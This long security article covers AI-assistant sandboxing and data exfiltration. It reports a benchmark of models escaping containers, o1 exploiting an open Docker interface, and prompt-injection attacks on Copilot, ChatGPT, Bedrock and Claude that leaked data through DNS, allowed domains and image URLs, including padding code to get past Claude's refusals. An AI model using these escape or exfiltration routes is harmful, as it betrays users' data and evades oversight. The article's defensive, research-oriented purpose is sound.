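The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets a hypervisor as the minimum level of isolation. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC considers that the separation a shared kernel provides is generally not a strong boundary on its own. The NCSC also recommends putting a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges the code doesn't need. Read strictly, the guidance rules out gVisor unless it runs inside a virtual machine.

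Before today's assistants existed, the British government's 2014 guidance *cloud security guidance separation* (since withdrawn) described the hypervisor as the typical way to keep cloud customers apart, with separate hardware as the alternative. NVIDIA gives builders of AI agents similar advice and names microVMs, Kata Containers and full virtual machines as suitable choices.

In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice on AI agents. It recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses and warns that agents may find weaknesses in their own controls and escape, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also advises organisations to separate, where possible, the place where the agent acts from the supporting systems and from the service that runs the model. The news site DIGIT reported that the advice includes a scale for isolation,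 from an agent running alongside other work with no isolation to an agent on dedicated hardware.

Copilot's sandbox may already have met the NCSC's minimum when Lahav broke out of it. If Hyper-V enclosed the whole machine he reached, it protected other customers but not John's data, which left through that machine's own internet connection.

### SandboxEscapeBench: models that try to get out

Lahav needed months and long experience to escape. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether language models could escape by themselves. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. In each, the model starts inside a container and has to read a file on the host. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

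Each task contains a known weakness, planted deliberately. Four of the weaknesses are in orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight are in the runtime or the container's settings, and six are in the kernel or the way the container shares it. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from one to five. A specialist would need less than ten minutes for a level-one task, such as one where the container has control of Docker itself. Level five includes kernel flaws that would take a specialist one to two hours.

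The model received a command line, usually with root rights in the container, and a network connection. The researchers told it to escape but not which weakness to look for. In the first round, nine models each attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. A run cost about $1. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in about half of their runs. Both escaped every time at levels one and two and in about 40% of runs at level three. The researchers reported no escapes by any model at levels four and five.

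They later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once. The percentages below come from the paper's updated results, and the last column shows the number of tasks with at least one escape in those results.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped | Tasks solved at least once, of 18 |
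|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 18 |

Marchand and colleagues give two overall success rates for Opus 4.5 in their text, 0.49 and 56%. The first is the share of runs that succeeded in the original results (44 of 90). They describe the second as a share of "samples", which normally means runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18). They use the same measure for Mythos Preview's 100%. The share of tasks solved at least once therefore rose from 56% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Mythos Preview, while the share of successful runs rose from about half to 84%.

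The updated results also show Opus 4.5 escaping in two of five tries on one level-five task, up from none in the original text. The researchers had noticed Opus 4.5 solving that task through a different old kernel flaw from the one they intended, which may explain the change.

Mythos Preview had 40 times the token limit of Opus 4.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's ability. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens raised success by roughly the same amount. But Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 also had the larger limit and solved only 14 or 15 tasks, so the limit can't account for all of Mythos Preview's lead.

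One level-four task resembles ChatMate. A networking flaw lets the container reach a badly written service on the host that should accept requests only from the host itself. Mythos Preview solved the task in two of five tries, and no other model solved it. With only five tries, a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 43%, by the paper's margins of error.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's attacks. They counted these runs as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and end the attempt. That reasoning holds only if someone investigates crashes. When Lahav's early attempts broke Copilot's sandbox, the platform discarded it each time, and he tried again in a new one.

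A low escape rate doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it gave up with tokens left. Its messages often included requests for proof that it had permission. That reluctance shouldn't count as part of the sandbox, because an attacker can try to persuade the model to continue.

When the researchers told the models in advance which weakness had been planted, Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, although GPT-5 improved little. Operators who patch slowly give attackers this kind of help, because the public record of a flaw describes where it is.

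These results are weak evidence about how secure an up-to-date, carefully configured container is. Every task had a known solution that didn't require the model to discover a new flaw, and some of the kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017. The researchers excluded attacks on hypervisors, and nobody watched for intruders. The researchers also told the model that it had permission to break out, whereas an office assistant would first have to be manipulated into trying.

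The benchmark shows that if a container has a known weakness, a capable model is likely to find and use it. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. Their results support this for containers that may be misconfigured or unpatched, which include many containers. The benchmark doesn't test microVMs, so it doesn't show that they are safer. The case for a hypervisor is that an attacker can reach less code.

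### Services, folders and management software that cross the boundary

An assistant's sandbox needs connections to the outside so that the provider can send in code and files, collect the results, and start and stop the sandbox. Choosing a stronger form of isolation does not make these connections safe.

In ChatMate, a service on the host accepted requests from the sandbox and carried them out as root. A hypervisor prevents code in a virtual machine from tampering with the host's memory, but it doesn't check whether a request to a service is dangerous. If Microsoft had run the same code in a Firecracker microVM and left a network route to that service, the service would still have carried out the requests as root.

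Lahav found other connections besides the faulty service. Two network ports belonging to an internal Azure management service were visible to his code. Two small files with network settings were stored on the host's disk, as was the folder for uploaded files. Microsoft had secured that folder against a common trick, in which an attacker leaves a program there that runs as root no matter who starts it. Lahav tried this and it failed, but the protection didn't help once he controlled the host.

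Management software deserves particular suspicion because it usually has high privileges. Marchand and colleagues, who are specialists, meant to leave exactly one weakness in each SandboxEscapeBench task, but while they were building the benchmark, models escaped by four routes they hadn't planned. Two of these routes used a remote login to the surrounding virtual machine, which still had its supplier's publicly known default password or key. The researchers fixed this by turning off password logins and replacing the key.

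In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI's o1 model found during a security test that someone had left Docker's control interface open on the machine running the test, and used it to start new containers and read protected files. The kernel worked as intended. Isolated code should never be able to reach a control interface for its host.

A boundary can also take effect too late. Rashidi describes two flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there. One let the agent run code from the folder before the user answered. The other let a malicious project send out data, including the keys to the user's Anthropic account, before the user confirmed. Anthropic has fixed both. Nothing from an untrusted source should take effect until the check on it has finished, and a microVM would not enforce that rule if the agent read the folder before starting the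 virtual machine.

### A checklist for buyers

A buyer usually can't inspect a vendor's sandbox and has to rely on the vendor's answers. It makes sense to ask about the sandbox's boundary first, because good answers to later questions matter less if the boundary is weak.

1. Ask which boundary is supposed to hold hostile code, and whether that code shares a kernel with the host or with other customers. For documents from outsiders, expect a hypervisor.
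2. Ask what an attacker with root on the machine around the container could reach, including the internet. "The sandbox has no network" answers this only if the limit also covers that machine.
3. Ask for a list of the services, folders and management programs that the sandboxed code can reach, and who reviews their security.
4. Find out whether every session gets a new sandbox, and whether the vendor destroys it afterwards.
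5. Ask how quickly the vendor patches the kernel, runtime and hypervisor, and whether it tells customers about flaws in the underlying platform. The public record of the ChatMate flaw didn't mention Copilot.
6. If the answers are vague, turn off the code interpreter for employees who don't need it, where the product allows this.

### A checklist for builders

1. Give each session its own microVM or full virtual machine. Put a container inside it, run the code there under an ordinary account, and make every file that root executes read-only for that account.
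2. Remove every route from the sandbox to services on the host. Where one has to stay, make the service authenticate callers and check their input as if it were open to the internet.
3. Share only the files that the session needs, and prevent programs in the shared folder from gaining extra rights. Software outside should treat anything it reads from that folder as hostile.
4. Keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets in a way that doesn't share them with the agent.
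5. Start the sandbox before the agent opens any untrusted material. If an action needs an exception to the isolation rules, ask the user each time, because NVIDIA considers one approval for many later actions inadequate.
6. Block network traffic by default, and enforce the block outside the virtual machine.
7. Destroy the sandbox after each session so that code and data don't accumulate in it. Investigate repeated crashes before letting the same user or document start another one.

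## Closing the routes by which data leaves

Long before AI assistants existed, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without any of the data leaking to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds.

The program can write data into storage that another program reads later. It can also use a legitimate channel, an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. If the bill is $104.17, the program might have set the cents to reveal two digits of an account number. Finally, it can use a covert channel, one that was never meant to carry information. If the program uses the processor heavily for one second and idles for the next, another program on the same computer can measure the load and read the pattern as ones and zeros.

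A secret can leak through any effect that an outsider can observe. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no malfunction to find. Lampson wrote that there is generally no sign when a program leaks confidential data.

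His remedy was to list every channel and block each one. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and doubted there was a rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

In an AI assistant, the untrusted program is whatever follows the planted instructions, whether that is the model or the code it runs. If the supplier's document makes the purchasing employee's assistant collect the salary tables, the tables can leave through any channel the vendor has missed.

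### Helpers outside the sandbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that reads and acts on the user's mail, chats and files. Its sandbox is meant to have no access to outside servers. But users need to get finished files back, so Microsoft provided a service that copies files between the sandbox and a storage area outside it. The service was connected to the internet and accepted the web address of the file to copy. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, published after Microsoft confirmed a fix in August 2026, shows that code in the sandbox could give the service any address.

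In the demonstration, a user asked Cowork to use a Skill found online to check a contract against a proposal. A Skill is a package of instructions that can include scripts. One script wrote the report the user wanted and also had the file service fetch a file from the attacker's server. The service saved that file in the sandbox, where the script read the attacker's command and ran it. To return the result, the script requested another file and put the result in the address. The attacker's server recorded the address, so the file didn't need to exist. The script checked for new commands every couple of seconds, and pressing Cowork's stop button didn't end it.

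The Cowork attack needed neither root access nor a sandbox escape, unlike ChatMate, which used the host's open internet connection. The code stayed in its sandbox and sent requests to a service that carried them out. The attacker could also steal more, because Cowork's sandboxed code could call the tools that read Outlook, SharePoint and Teams. The attacker could list the victim's messages and open a thread about a deal without persuading the model to do so.

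Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery. An outsider gets a server to make a request the outsider chose, using the server's network access. A confined program that can direct an unconfined one in this way is no longer confined.

Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw, eight weeks after PromptArmor reported it. PromptArmor doesn't describe the change. One good remedy is for the service to issue an identifier for each file and accept only those identifiers, so the code can't choose an address. If the service has to accept addresses, it should accept only locations in the customer's own storage and refuse redirects to anywhere else.

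Either remedy still lets the sandbox save files outside, since that is the purpose of the service. If the code can choose the folder, it may pick one that outsiders can open. The purchasing employee, for example, could easily have a folder she shares with the supplier.

PromptArmor sells monitoring of other companies' AI products, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the main claim. The demonstration depended on a user uploading a malicious Skill, though PromptArmor says a prompt injection could have led to the same result.

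### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). Servers pass the query along until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. The owner sees the full name in the query, and the part in front of the domain can be anything, including a line from a salary table. Data can therefore leave without the program ever connecting to the site. The owner can also send instructions back by replying with an address whose numbers stand for letters.

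A lookup resembles the bill in Lampson's note, in that it has to leave and the sender chooses part of what it contains.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet but left DNS lookups working. The researchers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and files, to act as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, the GPT answered normally while its code used the lookups to send the patient's name and the medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. The researchers also used the lookups to run their own commands in the sandbox.

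Custom GPTs have an official way to send data to other companies' services. When they use it, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. No such request appeared here because the approval step covered only that official route. This kind of step gives no protection on routes that its designers believe are closed.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use, but this is only mildly reassuring because a victim would have seen nothing unusual.

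Amazon Web Services (AWS) had the same problem in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. AWS originally advertised the "Sandbox" mode of the platform's code interpreter as "complete isolation with no external access". *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, shows that DNS lookups still reached the public internet. BeyondTrust's researchers planted instructions in a spreadsheet, and the model then wrote code that took commands from their server. They used these commands to copy customer records and passwords from storage that the interpreter had permission to read.

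The interpreter ran in Firecracker microVMs, which BeyondTrust praised as strong isolation. The attack did not test that isolation, because it used DNS lookups, which AWS had deliberately allowed so that the sandbox could find and reach S3, Amazon's storage service.

BeyondTrust reported the leak on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, then withdrew it "due to other factors". In December it decided to correct its description of Sandbox mode instead and recommended another mode to customers who wanted full control of their traffic. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April. A buyer who checked during those months could have learned that "no external access" was untrue only by noticing a change in the documentation.

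Limiting the number of lookups does little to protect small secrets. BeyondTrust's program put up to 60 characters in each lookup, enough for a password. A 100-kilobyte spreadsheet becomes roughly 133,000 characters in the encoding the researchers used, so it would need about 2,200 lookups. A monitor that detects bursts of lookups might catch the spreadsheet but would probably miss the password.

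The reliable fix is to give the sandbox no lookup service, or one that answers only for a short list of names. Microsoft had a similar restriction in the container that Lahav attacked, and his lookups failed, so a large product can work this way. A filter that blocks known malicious domains is much weaker because an attacker can register a new domain just before the attack. A list of permitted names protects the data only if an attacker can't receive data through any of the services on it.

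### Services on the list of permitted destinations

Anthropic's Claude also has a code interpreter, which Anthropic allowed to make network requests in 2025. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited these requests to a short list of permitted domains, or allow-list. Package managers are services from which programmers download ready-made code. Security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first domain on the list was Anthropic's own programming interface, which other software uses to send requests to Claude and store files.

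Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger's October 2025 report, shows how an attacker could extract data through a domain that Anthropic trusted. Anyone can open an Anthropic account and get a key that identifies it. In Rehberger's demonstration, a malicious document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file in the sandbox and upload it to the trusted domain with the attacker's key, which put the file in the attacker's account. According to the interface's documentation, each upload could be as large as 30 megabytes, half a million times the size of a 60-character lookup.

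The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. He got past the refusals by mixing in a lot of harmless code. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked only with network access switched on, which was the default on certain plans.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue outside its reward programme. Five days later it said that this had been a mistake and that the programme did cover such leaks. The route stayed open, and PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* repeated the attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. The user had connected a folder of property files and uploaded a Word document with hidden instructions. Claude then sent a loan estimate containing parts of social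 security numbers to the attacker's account, without needing the user's approval at any point. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it got the larger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route.

Anthropic's documentation had warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. This is a lot to ask of users who give Claude a folder so that they don't have to go through it themselves.

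Rehberger proposes letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A vendor could enforce this with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that all requests must pass through. The proxy would add the user's key to each request and reject any that arrived with a different key. This would close the route through Anthropic's interface without removing the features that depend on it.

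Data could still leave through the other permitted domains. Anthropic's documentation names GitHub as an approved service, and anyone with an account can upload to it. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other approved domains allowed similar attacks. A proxy that allows package downloads but blocks uploads would help, although it would have to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart. Customers who don't need the interpreter to download anything can turn off its network access.

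AgentCore's sandbox can reach S3, where any AWS customer, including an attacker, can rent storage. A company that uses AgentCore should also find out whether sandboxed code can write to another customer's storage.

### Storage that two sandboxes share

Data can reach an attacker from a sandbox with no outside connection if the attacker is another customer of the same service. In September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a report on a second leak in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran an internal package service that sandboxes from different accounts could all reach. Code in one sandbox could leave text in the descriptive information (metadata) attached to the service's packages, and code in another sandbox could read it.

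The attacker therefore needed only an ordinary ChatGPT account. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation containing one, or use a custom GPT configured with the instructions. When the victim next sent a message, ChatGPT answered it and also retrieved the attacker's command from the package service. In the demonstration, it read mail from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the contents on the same service for the attacker to collect.

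This is the storage channel from Lampson's note. A firewall at the edge of OpenAI's network could not have stopped the leak, because the stolen mail left the network only when the attacker's own ChatGPT session displayed it.

OpenAI shut down the package service, and the route had closed by the time Check Point finished its report. Vendors that still need such a service can make it read-only for sandboxes or give each tenant a separate copy. Read-only access can leave a narrower channel, because many package services cache recently requested packages to deliver them faster. One sandbox could request certain packages, and another could time requests for the same packages to learn which had been requested before. Separate copies would close this channel too, but they would need more storage and make first downloads slower. Nobody has reported such an attack on an assistant, and an attacker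 who can paste text into a description has no reason to use timing.

### The answer on the screen

Data can also leave through the assistant's answer. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, it left in the web address of an image in Copilot's reply. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, but Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), bypassed each of them.

To get past Microsoft's classifiers, Aim Labs worded the email as if its instructions were meant for its recipient and never mentioned AI. The researchers also wrote a long email with sections on common topics, such as new employees and leave of absence, so that Copilot would find it for many different questions.

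Copilot also filtered out links and images that pointed outside the company. But Markdown, the simple notation it uses to format answers, has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter missed a less common one.

The remaining obstacle was the browser. A web page can give the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images. Copilot's list had 29 entries, almost all of them Microsoft's own services, and did not include the attacker's server. Aim Labs therefore looked for a service on a permitted domain that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service had no such requirement. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then sent the attacker's server a request for an address containing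 the stolen data. According to Aim Labs, no setting available to administrators would have prevented this.

A year later, a second attack took data out by the same kind of route. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how an attacker sends the victim a genuine Microsoft link that opens Copilot's enterprise search with a question already filled in, much as in the Reprompt attack. One click makes Copilot follow the question as an instruction. It searches the victim's mail and writes an answer containing an image whose address includes the title of an email.

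Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such image into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. Copilot displays its answers piece by piece as the model writes them. The browser therefore requested the image as soon as it appeared, and the data had left before the safeguard took effect.

The content security policy was also still in place, but it permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When someone searches Bing using an image's address, Bing's servers fetch the image. The attacker made the victim's browser send Bing a request to analyse an image on the attacker's server. When Bing fetched the image, it delivered the email's title to that server.

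The list of allowed domains that Aim Labs published in 2025 included both Teams and Bing. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but data could still leave through Bing. The policy controls which domain the browser contacts, not what that domain's servers do next. A company's own firewall would have had the same difficulty, since it could detect only an employee's browser connecting to Bing.

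Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's subject line, where many services put login codes. It also claimed that an attacker could take calendar entries and files, which is plausible because Copilot can search them with the user's permissions. The Next Web reported that Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

Varonis recommends sanitizing the answer as the browser displays it and checking every permitted domain for services that fetch user-supplied URLs. That check is hard when a single entry, such as the one for Bing, covers every service under that domain. *EchoLeak* recommends several layers of defense, including strict content security policies and filters on the model's input and output.

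A vendor could avoid most of this work by never loading images from addresses the model has written. The application could still show pictures its own code selects, such as a colleague's photograph from the company directory. Users would lose little, since few ask a workplace assistant for pictures from other people's websites.

Links would remain a risk, because a link's address can carry data just as an image's can. A link does nothing until someone clicks it, but an employee is likely to click one labelled "view the supplier's full terms". The application can show the complete address and ask the user before opening it, or remove outside links unless they come unchanged from a document the user is allowed to read. Messages that the assistant sends as the user need a different control, because sending a message is an action, separate from how answers are displayed.

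### Finding and testing the exits

A company that buys an assistant can't do all of this itself. Customers could not change Cowork's file service or Copilot's content security policy. They can ask the vendor for the results of the steps below, and they can take those steps themselves for any agent they host.

1. List every component that can make a request to anything outside the sandbox. Include the machine around the sandbox, services that copy files, name lookups, package services, web search, connectors to other products, and the browser or app that displays the answer. Add every service that more than one customer's sandbox can write to.
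2. Block all of these requests by default, including lookups, and enforce the block outside the sandbox. For the display, this means loading nothing from addresses that the model wrote.
3. Allow an exception only for a feature that someone needs, and make it as narrow as the feature permits. Allow a single operation where possible, because a whole domain may contain services that nobody has checked.
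4. For each exception, ask who controls the destination. The owner of the domain is only part of the answer. Find out whether a stranger can open an account there and read what arrives, and whether the service will fetch an address that a stranger supplies.
5. Ask what the request can carry. An address, a name, a file or a key that the sandboxed code can choose freely is room for stolen data. Replace free choices with values that trusted software fills in.
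6. Try to send a harmless marker through each exception to an account or server that the tester controls. Check for its arrival at the destination, because an error message inside the sandbox proves nothing. In BeyondTrust's first test the connection appeared to fail, and the lookup had reached the researchers' server anyway.
7. Repeat the test when the vendor adds a feature or changes a fix. AWS withdrew its first fix within weeks.

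Steps 4 and 5 would have exposed each of the documented leaks:

| Exception | Who could receive the data | What a request could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork's file service | Anyone with a web server | Text in the address |
| Lookups from ChatGPT's and AgentCore's sandboxes | Anyone who owned a domain | Text in the name, up to 60 characters at a time in BeyondTrust's test |
| Anthropic's interface, from Claude's sandbox | Anyone with an Anthropic account | A whole file of up to 30 megabytes |
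| OpenAI's internal package service | Anyone with a ChatGPT account | Text in the metadata |
| Images from Teams and Bing in Copilot's answers | Anyone with a web server | Text in the address |

The risk depends on who can see what the assistant sends and how much data it can carry, and a strict limit on one can make up for a loose limit on the other. Sending whole files is fairly safe if only the company can read the destination, and a request with no free text is fairly safe even if strangers can see it. Such a request can still leak a little data, however. Suppose the assistant may open any of 16 approved web pages, and an attacker can see from public visitor counts which ones it opens. A sequence of five visits has 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, which is enough to encode any six-digit login code.

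An attacker would have to fool the assistant, get it to encode data in its page visits, and pick those visits out from everyone else's. That is much harder than putting the login code in the address of an image, so closing the easier routes first is a better use of a company's effort. If the data is sensitive enough to justify closing this route too, trusted software can download all 16 pages on a fixed schedule and let the assistant read the copies. An observer then can't learn anything from the visits about what the assistant has read, but the copies will sometimes be out of date.

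## Limiting what the assistant can reach and do as the user

Blocking exits limits where stolen data can go. A company can also limit what a manipulated assistant can collect and what it can do in the employee's name. The access checks built into these products help less with this than one might expect.

According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork uses delegated permissions, as Copilot does, and takes every action through the user's account. The access check therefore covers only which account the request comes from. When the hidden paragraph in the supplier's document makes the purchasing employee's assistant request the salary tables, nothing in the request records that the instruction came from the supplier.

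### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than AI assistants. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, lost its billing records. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and named it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

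The compiler had some rights from the customer and some from Tymshare, and no way to state which it was using for a given file. Hardy blames this rather than the compiler's code or the check. Tymshare's engineers first added a command for choosing between the two sets of rights, but some of their programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the customer had none for the billing file.

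An assistant with delegated permissions is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier can't open the salary tables but can refer to them in a document, and the assistant opens them with the employee's rights. The assistant is easier to misuse than the compiler was, because an attacker who plants instructions can choose the action as well as the file, whereas Tymshare's customer could choose only the file's name.

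Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent this, because the search happens outside it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that if a sandbox permits email, a manipulated assistant can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

OpenAI advises companies to use authorisation controls that remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". Delegated permissions meet that standard for files the employee can't open, but they don't protect the 40,000 files she can open.

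### Files nobody would have found

Oversharing means giving more people access to a file than need it. In most offices it does little visible harm. For example, a company's salary tables may have been open to all staff for years in a folder that nobody outside the personnel department had reason to visit. To find them, an employee would have had to guess that they existed and search for the right words. With an assistant, she can ask what her colleagues earn and get an answer with a link to the tables. An attacker benefits in the same way, because the planted text can describe the kind of file to look for without naming one.

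Microsoft's guide to oversharing lists many controls but gives no figure for how common the problem is. An industry average would be of limited use to a particular company, which can instead estimate its own exposure from a sample. Suppose someone checks 200 files chosen at random from the employee's 40,000 and finds six that she has no reason to see. That is 3%, or about 1,200 files. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 550 to 2,600, which is precise enough to decide whether a clean-up is urgent. A random sample can easily miss a single disastrous file, so the company should also search for obvious terms such as "salary" and "password" from an ordinary employee's account.

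### Cleaning up access rights

Removing access that nobody needs is the most dependable measure available. It limits every assistant that respects the permissions, as well as an attacker who has stolen the employee's password.

Microsoft recommends that new sharing links work for named people by default, rather than for the whole organisation. Its SharePoint Advanced Management tools can identify sites that may contain overshared or sensitive content. They can also restrict a site to members of one group, which overrides earlier permissions and shared links. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*, an analysis on a community site, advises keeping Cowork off or tightly limited until the most active sites have owners and someone has checked their external sharing.

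The main drawback of removing permissions is the labour it takes. Somebody has to know who uses each site, and removing the wrong permission stops someone's work. The benefit also fades as employees share new files.

Even after a perfect clean-up, the employee has access to everything her job requires, including the contracts and price lists that a dishonest supplier would most like to see.

### Excluding sites and labelled files

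A company can also let employees keep their access while hiding some material from the assistant. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery keeps a marked site out of Copilot and company-wide search, though people with access can still visit it. Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of chosen sites. Microsoft describes it as a temporary measure while a company reviews its permissions. With either setting, employees lose some ordinary search results as well as the assistant's help with the hidden material.

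A company can apply sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to individual files and emails, and use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to stop Copilot from using anything with that label. This depends on employees applying the labels and on Microsoft's software enforcing them.

According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using emails that the policy should have excluded. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the failure to a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, almost three weeks after the first report. Office365ITPros then tested the policy with a confidential message about an invented project. Copilot's reply revealed that an internal reference existed but did not disclose its contents.

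Press reports that Copilot summarised confidential emails were therefore correct. But according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That fits the error, since people are generally allowed to read their own sent mail and drafts. The spokesperson also said that data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a policy that failed to exclude the emails it covered.

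Microsoft's defence also leaves out why mail is excluded from an assistant even when its user is authorised to read it. The exclusion is meant to protect that mail if someone manipulates the assistant. While the error lasted, planted instructions could have made the assistant use confidential mail from those two folders. Nobody has reported that this happened.

A company should regularly test its exclusions with invented documents, as Office365ITPros did, and cover every folder where such documents normally end up. It should also check each product separately to confirm that a rule covers it. Collab365 reported that Microsoft still listed DLP support for Cowork as "coming soon" when Cowork became generally available.

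Encryption gives stronger protection to a small number of files. If a label encrypts a file, Copilot can summarise it only when the user has a specific right to extract its content, and Cowork can't read encrypted files at all. When encryption blocks the assistant, the employee has to do that part of the work without it.

### Granting access for one task

A narrower arrangement, based on Hardy's remedy, would start the assistant on each task with no access and give it only what the task needs. If the employee asked for a summary of the supplier's document, her choice of that file would also give the assistant access to it. The assistant could not open the salary tables, however well the planted text described them. Uploading one file to an assistant with no company search already works this way.

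Most employees want more than that. To answer "what did we agree with this supplier last year?", the assistant has to search, because the employee doesn't know in advance which files matter. A compromise is to limit the search to that supplier's folder, or to files her department owns, for the length of the task. She will sometimes have to widen the limit and ask again.

The arrangement fails if the assistant chooses its own limits after reading the document, because an attacker can plant text that persuades it to choose wider ones. The employee or ordinary software has to set the limits from her request before the model sees anything from outside. The old permissions also have to stop working for the assistant. If it can fall back on the employee's full account whenever a narrow grant proves too small, the grant provides no protection. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities on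 top of traditional access rules sometimes ended up with mainly the disadvantages of both.

### Approval, and the message that needed none

Many products prompt the user for approval before the assistant does anything that affects other people. According to Microsoft's instructions, Cowork does this before sensitive actions, "like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". The user sees a preview and can allow the action once or cancel it. They can also choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions in the same conversation.

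PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reports that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages without asking when the recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this. This exception to asking first looks sensible because a message to oneself reveals nothing to anyone else.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user added a Skill containing planted instructions, then asked Cowork to review the week's work. The instructions made Cowork get pre-authenticated download links for the user's recent files. Anyone with one of these links could download the file without logging in. Cowork put the links into the addresses of images on the attacker's server and posted the images in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

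The attack worked in all five trials. Given the usual margin of error, the true success rate could be as low as about 57%, which would still be more than enough for an attacker. The planted text took up five lines of an 81-line file. More documents leaked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models Cowork could choose from, than when Cowork selected the model automatically.

PromptArmor presents this as a design weakness, because each feature worked as Microsoft intended. The approval rule depended on the recipient, but the damage came from images in the message that contacted an outside server and links that gave access to files. An approval rule should cover everything an action can cause, including what happens when someone later opens the result.

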